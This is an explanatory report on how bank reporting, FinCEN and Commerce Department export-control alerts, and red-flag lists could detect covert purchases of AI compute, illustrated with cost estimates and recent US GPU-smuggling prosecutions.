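# Financial intelligence and anti-money-laundering tools for detecting covert purchases of AI compute

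## How financial surveillance works and what a hidden cluster would cost

Financial intelligence is information about payments, accounts and company ownership that governments use to find crime. Most of it comes from private firms. Nearly every country legally requires banks to identify their customers, keep records of their transactions and report any that look criminal. The United States passed an early law of this kind in 1970 to fight tax evasion and organised crime. Governments have since extended such laws to cover drug money, terrorism, sanctions evasion and weapons programmes.

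Some researchers now propose using financial surveillance to detect secret purchases of AI chips as well. Training a frontier AI system takes thousands of expensive specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. If governments agreed to forbid such training outside an approved regime, anyone who wanted to continue in secret would need a covert cluster, meaning a set of chips large enough for prohibited training and hidden from the authorities. The payments for it might be detectable. No such ban exists today, so most of the practical evidence comes from US export controls on AI chips for China.

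### What banks collect and what they report

Financial surveillance begins when a company opens an account. The bank carries out know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who the customer is, what its business is and what payments to expect. It also looks for the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if other names appear on its papers. Banks commonly ask about anyone who holds a quarter or more of the shares. They ask because a shell company, which has no real operations, can still hold an account and sign contracts. A front company is harder to spot because it has a real or apparent business that hides a purchase for somebody else.

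Once the account is open, the bank may have to file two main kinds of report. One is the cash report, which is required whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than a set sum in cash (long $10,000 in the United States), whether or not the transaction looks suspicious. Buyers don't pay for data centres in cash, so this rule does little to detect covert purchases of compute. A few countries, including Australia and Canada, also collect reports of international electronic transfers, which lets their authorities see cross-border payments that no bank has flagged as suspicious. The United States has no general requirement of that kind.

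The suspicious activity report (SAR), which many countries call a suspicious transaction report, matters more here. A bank must file one when a transaction looks linked to crime, and US banks must also file when they can find no apparent lawful purpose for a transaction. In practice, software compares each payment with the customer's expected pattern and with published red flags, which are signs that should prompt a closer look but do not prove an offence. Employees then review the alerts. The report is confidential, and the bank is not allowed to warn the customer. Filing it does not stop the payment. US banks generally have 30 days to file after they detect the suspicious facts, and servers can be shipped to another continent in that time.

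A national financial intelligence unit (FIU) receives and analyses SARs. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. An FIU can connect reports from different banks and pass its findings to police and prosecutors.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, wrote the standards that most of these national laws follow. The standards cover KYC, beneficial ownership, the information that must accompany a wire transfer, SARs, FIUs, and proliferation financing, which is money or financial services for weapons of mass destruction programmes. FATF assesses countries, publishes its findings, and puts those with weak controls on a public list for increased monitoring, called the grey list, but it cannot fine a bank or change a law. Banks elsewhere treat customers from grey-listed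 countries more warily, and some drop whole classes of customers or countries rather than manage the risk that each one poses, a practice called de-risking.

### One payment, followed from buyer to seller

Suppose a trading company in Southeast Asia orders $5 million of AI servers from a distributor in California and pays by wire.

The buyer's bank has the most information about the buyer. It holds the KYC file and the account history, and it can ask for an invoice. If the company told the bank that it imports electronics, and has imported them for years, a payment for servers looks normal. If the company opened its account last month, received $5 million on Monday from a firm with no visible connection to it and sent the money abroad on Tuesday, the software will probably raise an alert. The timing and source of the funds would trigger that alert whether or not the money was for servers.

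Most banks outside the United States cannot reach the dollar payment system directly, so they go through a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for other banks and makes payments for them. The correspondent in New York has met neither the company sending the money nor the one receiving it. It receives a message with the two names, their account details, usually an address, an amount, and a free-text field of about 140 characters that may hold only an invoice number. It screens the names against sanctions lists and passes the money on. But it handles payments for the customers of many banks, so it may notice that one distributor is receiving money from a dozen new companies at a single address. Correspondent banking also lets US authorities see dollar payments between foreign companies.

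The seller's bank knows that its customer sells servers, a business that depends on large payments from abroad. It knows little more about the buyer than the correspondent bank does.

Three banks have now handled the payment, and quite possibly none of them knows it was for GPUs. The distributor knows, because the purchase order lists the GPU models. The freight forwarder has a packing list, and customs has a declaration. Banks see such documents mainly when they finance the trade, for example through a letter of credit, under which a bank promises to pay once it receives the right documents. Most trade runs on open account, where the seller ships and the buyer pays later, or on prepayment, and the bank just moves the money. Even a bank that has the documents can only check that they agree with one another. Trade-based money laundering, which moves or disguises value through false prices,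 quantities or descriptions, depends on that weakness.

The FIU learns of the payment only if one of the banks reports it, or if the country collects transfer reports as Canada does. Once police have a name from a SAR, an informant or a customs seizure, they can compel the banks to hand over full account records and trace the money in both directions. This can work well because the money in chip-smuggling cases has often moved through ordinary banks. In one prosecution, investigators said the defendants had received more than $3.8 million in wire transfers from China, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. Bank data are much more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one, and a verification regime has to do both.

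### The price of the target

How conspicuous the spending would be depends on how much of it there is. A US indictment supplies a usable price. Prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian company named Earthmade Computer, ordered 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips for about $7.6 million and that the servers ended up in China, as the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports. Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* dates the order to January 2024. No court has ruled on the charges, but the arithmetic needs only the price:

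- $7.6 million ÷ 27 servers ≈ $281,000 per server
- $281,000 ÷ 8 GPUs per server, the usual number ≈ $35,000 per GPU
- 10,000 GPUs ÷ 8 = 1,250 servers, and 1,250 × $281,000 ≈ $350 million

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a later price. It puts 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each, so 10,000 would cost about $310 million. Neither figure is a quotation for late 2026, and the same capability should get cheaper because newer chips generally give more computing per dollar than the H100, which dates from 2022. A range of $300 million to $350 million is good enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

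That sum leaves out networking, buildings and power, though power, at least, costs little by comparison. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents (computing power equal to that of 10,000 H100s) draw about 10 megawatts. Over 290 days, that comes to roughly 70,000 megawatt-hours. At an illustrative $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost $5.6 million, less than 2% of the price of the servers, so investigators tracing payments should look for hardware purchases before electricity bills.

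What could such a cluster do? Researchers measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary sums that a chip performs. An H100 can manage about 10¹⁵ of them a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs lose much of that to communication and waiting, so assume 40% utilisation:

- 10,000 GPUs × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second
- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days
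- 10²⁵ operations take a tenth of that, about 29 days

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation in their cost estimates. Those settings would cut the 290 days to about 116, partly because an H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit. The table uses the slower case and the 2024 price.

| H100s | Cost of servers | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
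| 100 | $3.5 million | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | $35 million | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | $350 million | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | $3.5 billion | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The relevant column depends on a ban's training limit, and the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found one with a limit of 10²⁵ and two with a limit of 10²⁷. A violator would need 100,000 H100s, costing $3.5 billion, to exceed the loosest limit within 290 days. Exceeding the strictest in the same time would take only 100 chips, costing $3.5 million, and many ordinary companies spend that much on machinery. Even 10²⁴ FLOP is a substantial amount of training. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was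 close to the frontier when it was released in early 2025. A thousand H100s could do that much training in under four months.

Spending $350 million, the price of the 10,000-GPU cluster, is routine for a large cloud company but should be startling for a small trading firm. Even so, prosecutors say that Earthmade received more than $176 million, about half that price, from two Malaysia-based companies in ten months of 2024.

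### What the verification proposals claim

Financial intelligence has a modest place in the small literature on how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest description, listing it as one of ten methods. Under its proposal, banks would flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware and monitor payments to known chip manufacturers, and the results would be compared with customs data. As precedent, the paper cites the US system of suspicious activity reports (SARs), including a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million.

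Bribery cases are a real precedent, but they make the method look more effective than it would be for detecting covert compute purchases. Bribe money tends to look suspicious because an official or middleman holds more than a salary can explain. A company that buys servers with its own capital shows no such discrepancy. Comparing financial records with customs data is a better idea because customs records describe the goods, which bank records do not. Governments would have to combine data that separate agencies usually hold.

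Wasil and colleagues also note that buyers can get around their method with shell corporations and other techniques for evading financial reporting. Shell corporations put an unfamiliar name on the payment and split one large purchase into several that appear to come from unrelated customers of different banks.

Financial intelligence is sometimes classed as a national technical means, a method that a country can use without the consent of the country it suspects. That description fits dollar payments that cross a border, but not a Chinese ministry's purchase of Chinese chips in yuan from a Chinese firm, because the banks involved report to China's own financial intelligence unit. Foreign spies might still obtain the records, but they would not be relying on anti-money-laundering compliance.

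Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic. They reason that a covert AI project might leave a substantial money trail because such projects cost so much, and they suggest monitoring purchases of raw materials, chips and data-centre components. They rate the feasibility as "High" and put the time needed at less than a year. In their scheme, a high rating means that the method faces no major technological hurdle. It does not estimate how many covert purchases the method would catch. The ratings also assume political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart report low confidence in most of them. The ratings therefore support a plausible but rather limited claim that governments could set up such monitoring quickly if they badly wanted to.

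Other researchers have mostly overlooked financial intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten found it in only two of the eight proposals they reviewed, those by Wasil and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. The second cites the first as previous work, so the two are close to a single line of thought. A more recent paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), calls financial and procurement intelligence "very well-suited" to exposing training spread over many sites, but concedes that no conventional intelligence tool alone defeats a determined state.

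Financial evidence would be most useful for finding clusters that are hard to identify from their physical signs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, when nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to resemble what hospitals and hotels have on their roofs, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if they are actively concealed. But smaller clusters also leave a weaker financial trail, because the cost falls from $350 million for 10,000 chips to $35 million for 1,000.

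Sales and ownership records already account for most chips without help from banks. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these as well, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A cluster of 10,000 chips would be about 1% of those. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is or what it is computing.

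The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also have authorities collect several years of sales records from chip makers, server manufacturers and distributors. They argue that even a secret government programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Sales records give the model and quantity of the chips, which wire transfers do not. They also show the buyer's name, and bank records can help identify who was behind it.

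*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes extending KYC to large cloud providers, which rent out computing power. They would verify their customers, keep records of use and report suspicious activity, much as banks do. Unlike a bank, a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long. The proposal does not cover buyers who own their servers.

### Export controls are not a ban

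Nearly everything known about the money behind illicit AI chips comes from the enforcement of US export controls, which forbid less than a ban would. The rules depend on where the goods are going. The US Commerce Department requires a licence to ship servers like Earthmade's to China but, as the Los Angeles Times notes, not to Malaysia or Singapore. An American company may buy the same servers, keep them in California and train whatever it likes. The offence is diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a user or country other than the declared one, often through a transshipment hub, a place where goods stop on their way elsewhere.

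Banks file suspicious activity reports when something looks linked to a crime, and for covert compute purchases that crime is currently an export violation. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a three-count indictment in which the money-laundering count depends on the alleged smuggling, because laundering in US law requires an underlying crime. The red flags that banks watch for are also signs of possible export violations, such as new companies in transshipment hubs, Chinese owners behind foreign buyers and payments from third countries.

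The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would create a new offence, in every country, of keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Three ordinary eight-GPU servers, worth about $840,000, would exceed that limit. The goods might never cross a border, in which case there would be no customs declaration to compare with the payment and no suspicious route. The offence would also depend on the total held, so each purchase could be innocent on its own, and a bank sees only the purchases that pass through its own accounts.

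A ban would make the banks' task easier in one respect. Thousands of lawful buyers now pay server distributors, so such a payment is almost no evidence of a covert purchase. If the law allowed large quantities of AI chips to go only to registered facilities, a bank could check the buyer against the register and treat a large payment from anyone else as a red flag in itself. The bank would still have to know that the payment was for chips. It could guess this from the seller's name if the seller was a chip maker or a specialised distributor, but not if it was a general electronics wholesaler.

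Chips bought before the ban would pose a separate problem. Those purchases were legal, so banks had no reason to report them, and investigators would have to search old account records instead. FATF's standards require banks to keep transaction records for at least five years. If a bank keeps them no longer, its record of a cluster bought in January 2024 could be gone by early 2029.

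## The FinCEN and Commerce Department alerts on export-control evasion

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US authorities began asking banks to look for smuggled technology as well as criminal money. FinCEN worked with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. They issued an alert about Russia in June 2022, a supplement in May 2023 and a notice about the rest of the world in November 2023. These documents are the closest thing to a template for an alert on covert compute purchases, and the last already mentions AI chips.

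### How a key term connects reports

The agencies gave banks lists of red flags and key terms, which are codes to enter in a SAR. The term for Russia is FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS. The November notice, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), introduced FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT for other countries. Bank employees enter the term in a field for notes to FinCEN and repeat it in the narrative, where they describe what they saw. They also tick a box for other suspicious activity and write "Export Evasion" beside it. If they know the product, they add a code for its industry.

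The key term helps analysts find relevant reports among the millions of SARs that US institutions file each year. Without it, a report about a chip distributor with odd wire transfers looks much like a report about any other company with such transfers. With a common label, an analyst can retrieve every report in which a bank flagged suspected export evasion and compare the names, addresses and accounts. One bank may have reported a distributor in Texas, and another a trading company in Dubai that pays it. The analyst can connect the two reports even though neither bank knows about the other's.

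A bank can file a report without establishing that anyone broke export law, as the law firm Steptoe noted in *New Joint Alert Puts Export Compliance Focus on Financial Institutions*. But it must suspect export evasion to use the key term. If it notices only that a customer received a large sum and sent it abroad the next day, it will probably file an ordinary SAR, which a search for the key term will miss.

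FinCEN can also search reports without a label. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes an operation against money laundering along the Mexican border in which FinCEN analysed about 87,000 SARs and more than a million cash reports to find leads. Analysts could presumably search for the names of AI server distributors in the same way, if their superiors made it a priority.

### What a bank can see

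The law firm Thompson Hine counted 22 red flags in the June 2022 alert and nine more in the May 2023 supplement, which also listed high-priority goods by customs code. The November 2023 notice has 13 red flags, which suit AI chips best because they are not specific to Russia. The agencies did not sort the flags by the information a bank would need to spot them, so the right-hand column is an inference from what wire transfers and trade documents usually contain.

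| Red flag in the November 2023 notice | What a bank needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|
| The payer is in a possible transshipment hub, or the goods take an unusual route | The payment message for the payer, shipping papers for the route |
| A payment due from a country of concern switches at the last minute to another country or company | Payment records, if the bank knew the original plan |
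| An open-account sale involves a transshipment hub, or the payment memo names a sensitive technology | The payment message, if somebody filled in the memo |
| A name or address resembles one on a US restricted list | The payment message and the lists |
| A company shares premises or owners with a listed party | An address for the premises, ownership records for the owners |
| A company has little or no web presence | Its name and a web search |
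| A supposedly civilian user has the address of a military site | The user's address, which may differ from the payer's |
| The customer withholds details of the end user, the end use or its own ownership | An employee who asks |
| The customer's telephone code does not match the destination of the goods | The customer file and shipping papers |
| The goods do not fit the buyer's line of business | The customer file and an invoice |
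| The buyer pays far more than the market price | An invoice with the model and quantity |
| The party due to receive the goods looks like a mail centre, trading company or logistics firm | Shipping papers |
| A letter of credit consigns the goods to the issuing bank, and the papers omit the end user | The letter of credit and its supporting papers |

Banks can check roughly the first six flags from payment data and public sources, but most of those are weak evidence. Thousands of honest companies pay from Singapore or Hong Kong, and many small wholesalers have no website. The flags that require trade documents are often stronger evidence. For example, a buyer who pays nearly twice the market price for a GPU server may be unable to buy one legally. But a bank that sees only a $2 million wire cannot tell whether the buyer paid for seven servers at $281,000 each or four at $500,000.

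FinCEN and BIS told banks to weigh all the circumstances rather than rely on a single red flag. They also asked banks to review "available commodity descriptions" for certain technologies, including AI chips and GPUs, though wire transfers often don't include a description.

### What the Russian alerts produced

The best public evidence is FinCEN's September 2023 analysis, *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data*, which found 333 reports that institutions had filed with the Russian key term between 28 June 2022 and 12 July 2023, or about six a week. Banks and other deposit-takers filed 96% of them. The reports described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, an average of about $3 million each.

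The $1 billion includes attempted transactions and payments that were never completed, so it does not measure the value of smuggled goods. It also includes reports that continue or amend earlier ones, so the same money may be counted more than once. Some of the transactions took place as early as April 2016, six years before the first alert. *Banks Report U.S. $1BN of Suspected Russian Export Control Evasion* (Atkins, 2023) quotes the trade lawyer Anthony Rapa, who thought the figure high for illicit diversion and pointed out that it covered only what had come to light. Nobody knows how much evasion there was in total, so the share that banks caught is also unknown.

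The individual cases are more informative. In one, a US manufacturer of fluid-transfer components received wires from Russia between December 2021 and October 2022. A company in Central Asia then paid it until January 2023. A bank could see that change in its wire records without knowing which components the manufacturer had sold. In another case, a bank noticed that an electronics retailer in the United Arab Emirates was dealing with companies in largely unrelated lines of business in seven places, including Estonia and the British Virgin Islands. The bank could not work out what the payments were for and reported them.

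FinCEN found that in most cases the transaction details did not specify the exact item. Banks instead identified the company's industry from KYC files, open research, or invoices when available. They also saw foreign buyers' payments pass through US correspondent accounts. The reports listed subject addresses in the US 976 times, in Russia 322 times, in China 130 times and in Hong Kong 126 times. This is consistent with US banks knowing American sellers much better than foreign buyers.

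According to FinCEN, the reports helped BIS agents open new investigations and strengthen existing ones, some of which ended in the detention or seizure of goods. BIS also used the reports to add organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified US goods. But FinCEN gave no number for the investigations, seizures or listings, and the two agencies were describing the value of their own scheme. The claim that the reports were useful is credible, but it is unknown how many of the 333 reports were useful.

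The Russian results may also overstate how well the method would work for compute. Most of the relationships in the reports began before the invasion, so banks could see a customer's payments change when the controls took effect. A new company buying AI servers has no earlier payments to compare. The controls on Russia were also so broad that any electronics payment with a Russian connection was suspect, while most purchases of AI servers today are legal. The analysis came out two months before FinCEN and BIS introduced the worldwide key term, so it does not show how well banks detect chips bound for China.

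### Commerce's guidance to banks and chip sellers

BIS went further in October 2024 by telling banks that they could be breaking export law themselves. Its *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) concerns General Prohibition 10, which bars banks of any nationality from financing or servicing goods under US export jurisdiction if they know of a past, imminent or intended violation. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and a bank cannot avoid it by choosing not to look. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Commerce’s BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance*, described this as apparently the first formal sign that BIS might take enforcement action against banks directly. In the 2023 notice, FinCEN and BIS put the maximum administrative fine at $353,534 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever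 is greater, so a $10 million payment could expose a bank to a $20 million fine.

BIS picked out four of the 2023 red flags that may each be enough to give a bank knowledge of a violation: a customer's refusal to provide details, a name resembling one on a restricted list, premises shared with a listed party, and a last-minute change of payment route. It also added the use of an address it considers high-risk. A bank can notice all of these without seeing an invoice. BIS does not expect banks to check for them before payment, because it accepts that they will usually lack the information to assess every transaction. Instead, banks should review payments afterwards and refuse further business with the same parties if they cannot resolve the problem. BIS recommends immediate screening only for cross-border payments that probably relate to exports. That screening covers only certain lists, such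 as military-intelligence bodies in China, Russia and eight other countries, so it will miss newly registered companies.

Under the guidance, after a bank files a SAR, BIS may also give it enough information to establish that a violation has occurred or is coming. The bank must then stop servicing the goods, and may have to drop the customer. This is probably the most useful part of the guidance against covert compute purchases, because filing a SAR does not by itself stop a transaction. It could block a buyer's later orders even when the first has already gone through.

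BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) gives more specific advice, listing 11 red flags for companies that handle advanced chips or servers containing them. A bank with the right names and addresses could check five of them: a residential address for an order too big for personal use, a negligible or inconsistent online presence, an address shared with or similar to that of a listed party, an "end user" located at a law office or virtual office, and a purchaser in a country to which exports need a licence. The bank may still check the wrong company, because it knows who is paying, and the payer may not be the end user.

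The seller is better placed to check four others. It can see whether the customer bought advanced chips before the US controls began in October 2022, and whether its purchases rose sharply afterwards. It can ask where the servers will go and where the customer's parent company has its headquarters. It can also check whether the recipient is the kind of business that needs so many chips. But each seller knows only its own sales. A customer that looks new may have been buying from a competitor for years, and a chip maker or customs authority might be able to see those purchases.

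The remaining two warning signs concern whoever runs the machines. BIS wants sellers to be wary if a data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space, or if a cloud provider cannot confirm that none of its users is headquartered in China. It suggests written attestations backed by site visits or independent auditors, and extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more (10 megawatts is about the size needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents). Banks will not inspect data centres themselves, but they could ask a customer for a copy of the attestation at very little cost.

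FinCEN has not turned this advice into a public alert for banks. As of 18 June 2026, its public list of alerts, advisories and notices included none devoted to AI chips. Those from 2026 cover subjects such as Iranian front companies, health-care fraud and human trafficking around the football World Cup. FinCEN also sends banks non-public advisories, so a confidential one on chips may exist. The 2023 notice is still the main public document in which FinCEN asks banks to watch for AI chips, and it mentions them in a list that also includes hypersonic and quantum technologies.

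### A trial set of compute red flags

A dedicated alert might describe a case like the following invented one. A company registered in Malaysia eight months ago and told its bank that it would rent computing power to local businesses, with an expected turnover of $2 million in its first year. One Monday it receives a $17 million shareholder loan from an investment firm in Hong Kong. That Friday it wires $16.9 million to a specialised distributor in California for 60 servers containing a total of 480 H100s, at the 2024 price of about $281,000 per server. The payment memo contains only an invoice number. One of the company's directors also runs another new company, which recently bought servers through a different bank.

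A genuine cloud start-up of the same age might place the same order with money it has just received from a venture capital fund. This start-up has leased space in a data centre, hired engineers and given its bank the address where it will install the servers. The six red flags in the table adapt the official ones to information that banks or FIUs could plausibly obtain. The thresholds are illustrative.

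| Proposed red flag | Who could notice it | Covert buyer | Genuine start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company less than two years old pays over $1 million to a maker or specialised seller of AI servers | Buyer's bank, or seller's bank if it looks up the buyer | Yes | Yes |
| Most of the money arrived within two weeks of the purchase | Buyer's bank | Yes | Yes |
| The purchase is several times the turnover the company forecast when it opened its account | Buyer's bank | Yes | Probably |
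| The company spends nothing on data-centre space, power or technical staff within three months of the purchase | Buyer's bank | Yes | No |
| The buyer shares a director, owner or address with another recent buyer of AI servers | FIU, or sometimes a correspondent bank | Yes | No |
| The buyer will not say where the servers will go or who will use them | Buyer's bank or seller, if either asks | Yes | No |

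Software could apply the flags for company age, sudden funding and forecast turnover within a day, but these fit honest start-ups almost as well as covert buyers and would produce many false alarms during an investment boom. The flags that better distinguish the two take longer or need more cooperation. A lack of payments for data-centre space means little on the day of the purchase but is more suspicious three months later. An FIU needs information about both companies to find a shared director, and it may have none if their banks reported nothing. An employee can easily ask where the servers will go, but first has to decide that the question is worth asking.

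If the Malaysian company refuses to answer, its bank should file a SAR. Under the 2024 guidance, the bank risks liability if it keeps processing payments for goods under US export jurisdiction. That would make a second order harder, but the first $16.9 million has already reached California. The trial also makes the bank's job easier by assuming a new buyer whose money arrives all at once. An established cloud company paying from its own revenue would probably trigger none of the flags that software can apply quickly.

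Under a ban, a register of approved facilities would make the question about location much more useful. Governments would also need new law and a new key term, because General Prohibition 10 and the existing key term, "Export Evasion", cover only export violations.

### If banks never see the goods

These flags arguably still depend on the bank knowing that a payment is for AI servers. Often it does not, because buyers pay for most trade by plain wire transfer. BIS itself concedes that banks cannot assess every payment, and most of the Russian reports contain no item descriptions.

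The Russian reports offer a partial answer. Banks often needed only to know the seller's industry and notice that its customers had changed. They could do something similar for distributors that specialise in AI servers, but not for general electronics wholesalers.

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) become more useful once investigators have a name to search for. Suppose the distributor in California tells BIS that the Malaysian company will not disclose where it is installing the servers. An analyst searches for the company and finds a SAR that its US correspondent bank filed months earlier about an unexplained $16.9 million. That report may have been too vague to justify an investigation on its own, but it can now lead investigators to the company's bank in Malaysia, whose records can lead them to the Hong Kong firm that supplied the money. FinCEN reported a similar result with Russia,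 where financial activity led directly to enforcement when investigators combined it with BIS's own data.

However, waiting for a name from elsewhere takes time. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 480 H100s would need about 60 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. A US bank has 30 days to file its report, which is half that time. If the distributor's tip arrives six months after the payment, investigators may still find the chips, but the training run could be over.

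## The money trail in the US chip-smuggling prosecutions

Four US prosecutions announced between November 2025 and October 2026 show how buyers paid for smuggled AI chips. The smallest involves $3.9 million in wire transfers and the largest about $2.5 billion in server sales. All four concern diversion to China, not mere possession of chips, which a ban would forbid. A Houston businessman, his company and a broker in the largest case have pleaded guilty. The accusations against everyone else are unproven.

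### Janford Realtor

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor, of Tampa, Florida, as a front company that its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used to buy Nvidia GPUs and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, Janford never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors also charged Jing Chen, a student in Tampa, and Brian Raymond, whose Alabama electronics company allegedly supplied the chips. Fortune (2025) reports that Ho, Li and Chen allegedly found customers in China first, then placed orders through Janford and a second American company. The money came directly from China in wire transfers of more than $3.89 million.

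The alleged conspiracy ran from September 2023 to November 2025. Two exports brought a total of 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, into China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two other exports, the first containing ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the second containing 50 H200s. Prosecutors say the four defendants used fake contracts and lied about the destination. They charged all four with conspiring to launder money, and also charged Ho with nine counts of money laundering and Raymond with seven.

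Janford's bank had a fair chance of noticing something wrong, because paying an electronics company for GPUs does not fit a realtor's business. But the name may also have helped the defendants. Foreigners buy a lot of property in Florida, so money from China arriving in a realtor's account could look normal.

### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

The best-documented payments come from Hao Global, a Houston company. It and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities in October 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. That figure overstates what arrived, since Hsu had agreed to buy more than 7,000 GPUs but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026)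 counts 1,776 as having reached China, based on the plea deal.

Hsu bought from the computer maker Lenovo, which prosecutors have not accused of wrongdoing. The Wire China, a news site, describes two orders, citing court papers. In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 baseboards (circuit boards that each hold up to eight GPUs) for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for an American user, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. According to Covering Katy, a local news outlet in Texas, he labelled the goods "Computer Servers" on the shipping papers and sent them to Singapore on 25 November, then to Hong Kong.

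The second order left an almost textbook money trail. On 15 January 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards containing 2,400 GPUs. He told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand.

A bank could find this odd without seeing an invoice, because a small company received a round sum from a foreign firm in another line of business and passed all of it on within two days. Across the scheme, more than $50 million in wire transfers originated in China, and Hsu's Chinese customers paid through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. But probably only Hao Global's own bank could see both the foreign payments coming in and the domestic payments going out. Lenovo called its part "a standard U.S. domestic sale",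 and its bank would have seen only one American business paying another.

Commerce Department agents stopped the first 32 baseboards of the second order in Atlanta on 24 February 2025. Hsu then began using warehouses around New York, where workers allegedly covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Prosecutors say the group exported the chips to Canada as "adapters".

In early May, agents "received information" about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent in an undercover agent and quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them, and a person linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million to return them. After a team inspected the chips, an associate wired the money to a US government-controlled account. Prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong with smuggling conspiracy over the relabelling and Benlin Yuan with conspiring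 to violate export law over the inspection. Both have pleaded not guilty.

### Earthmade Computer

The case of Earthmade, the Californian company whose order of 27 servers supplied the H100 price used earlier, shows how a payment can match false paperwork. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that two Malaysia-based shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. The payments averaged $17.6 million a month.

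Shipping companies normally charge for moving goods, and the buyer pays for the goods themselves. A bank that looked up the two payers could have asked why shipping companies were buying servers. But it would have found no sign of China in the payments. Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, allegedly gave manufacturers documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, and the money came from Malaysia. Prosecutors do not say in their public account who supplied the shipping companies with that money. Comparing the payer's country with the declared destination would have raised a question about Hao Global, but not about Earthmade.

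The declared customers might have attracted more attention. Prosecutors accuse Lui of using a false identity to create records for a Malaysian customer with no real operations, according to *Mỹ bắt nghi phạm tuồn máy chủ AI*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. In another alleged shipment, 92 servers travelled through Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong to a company in Hangzhou. The Los Angeles Times reports that the indictment also names the Chinese government as a buyer.

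Lui's history could also have prompted questions. He ran a hotpot restaurant that closed in 2021 and founded Earthmade the same year, according to *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國 華男不認罪 家屬痛哭*, a report in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal. Going from a restaurant to nine-figure server sales within three years is unusual, though some honest resellers also grew very fast in the AI boom.

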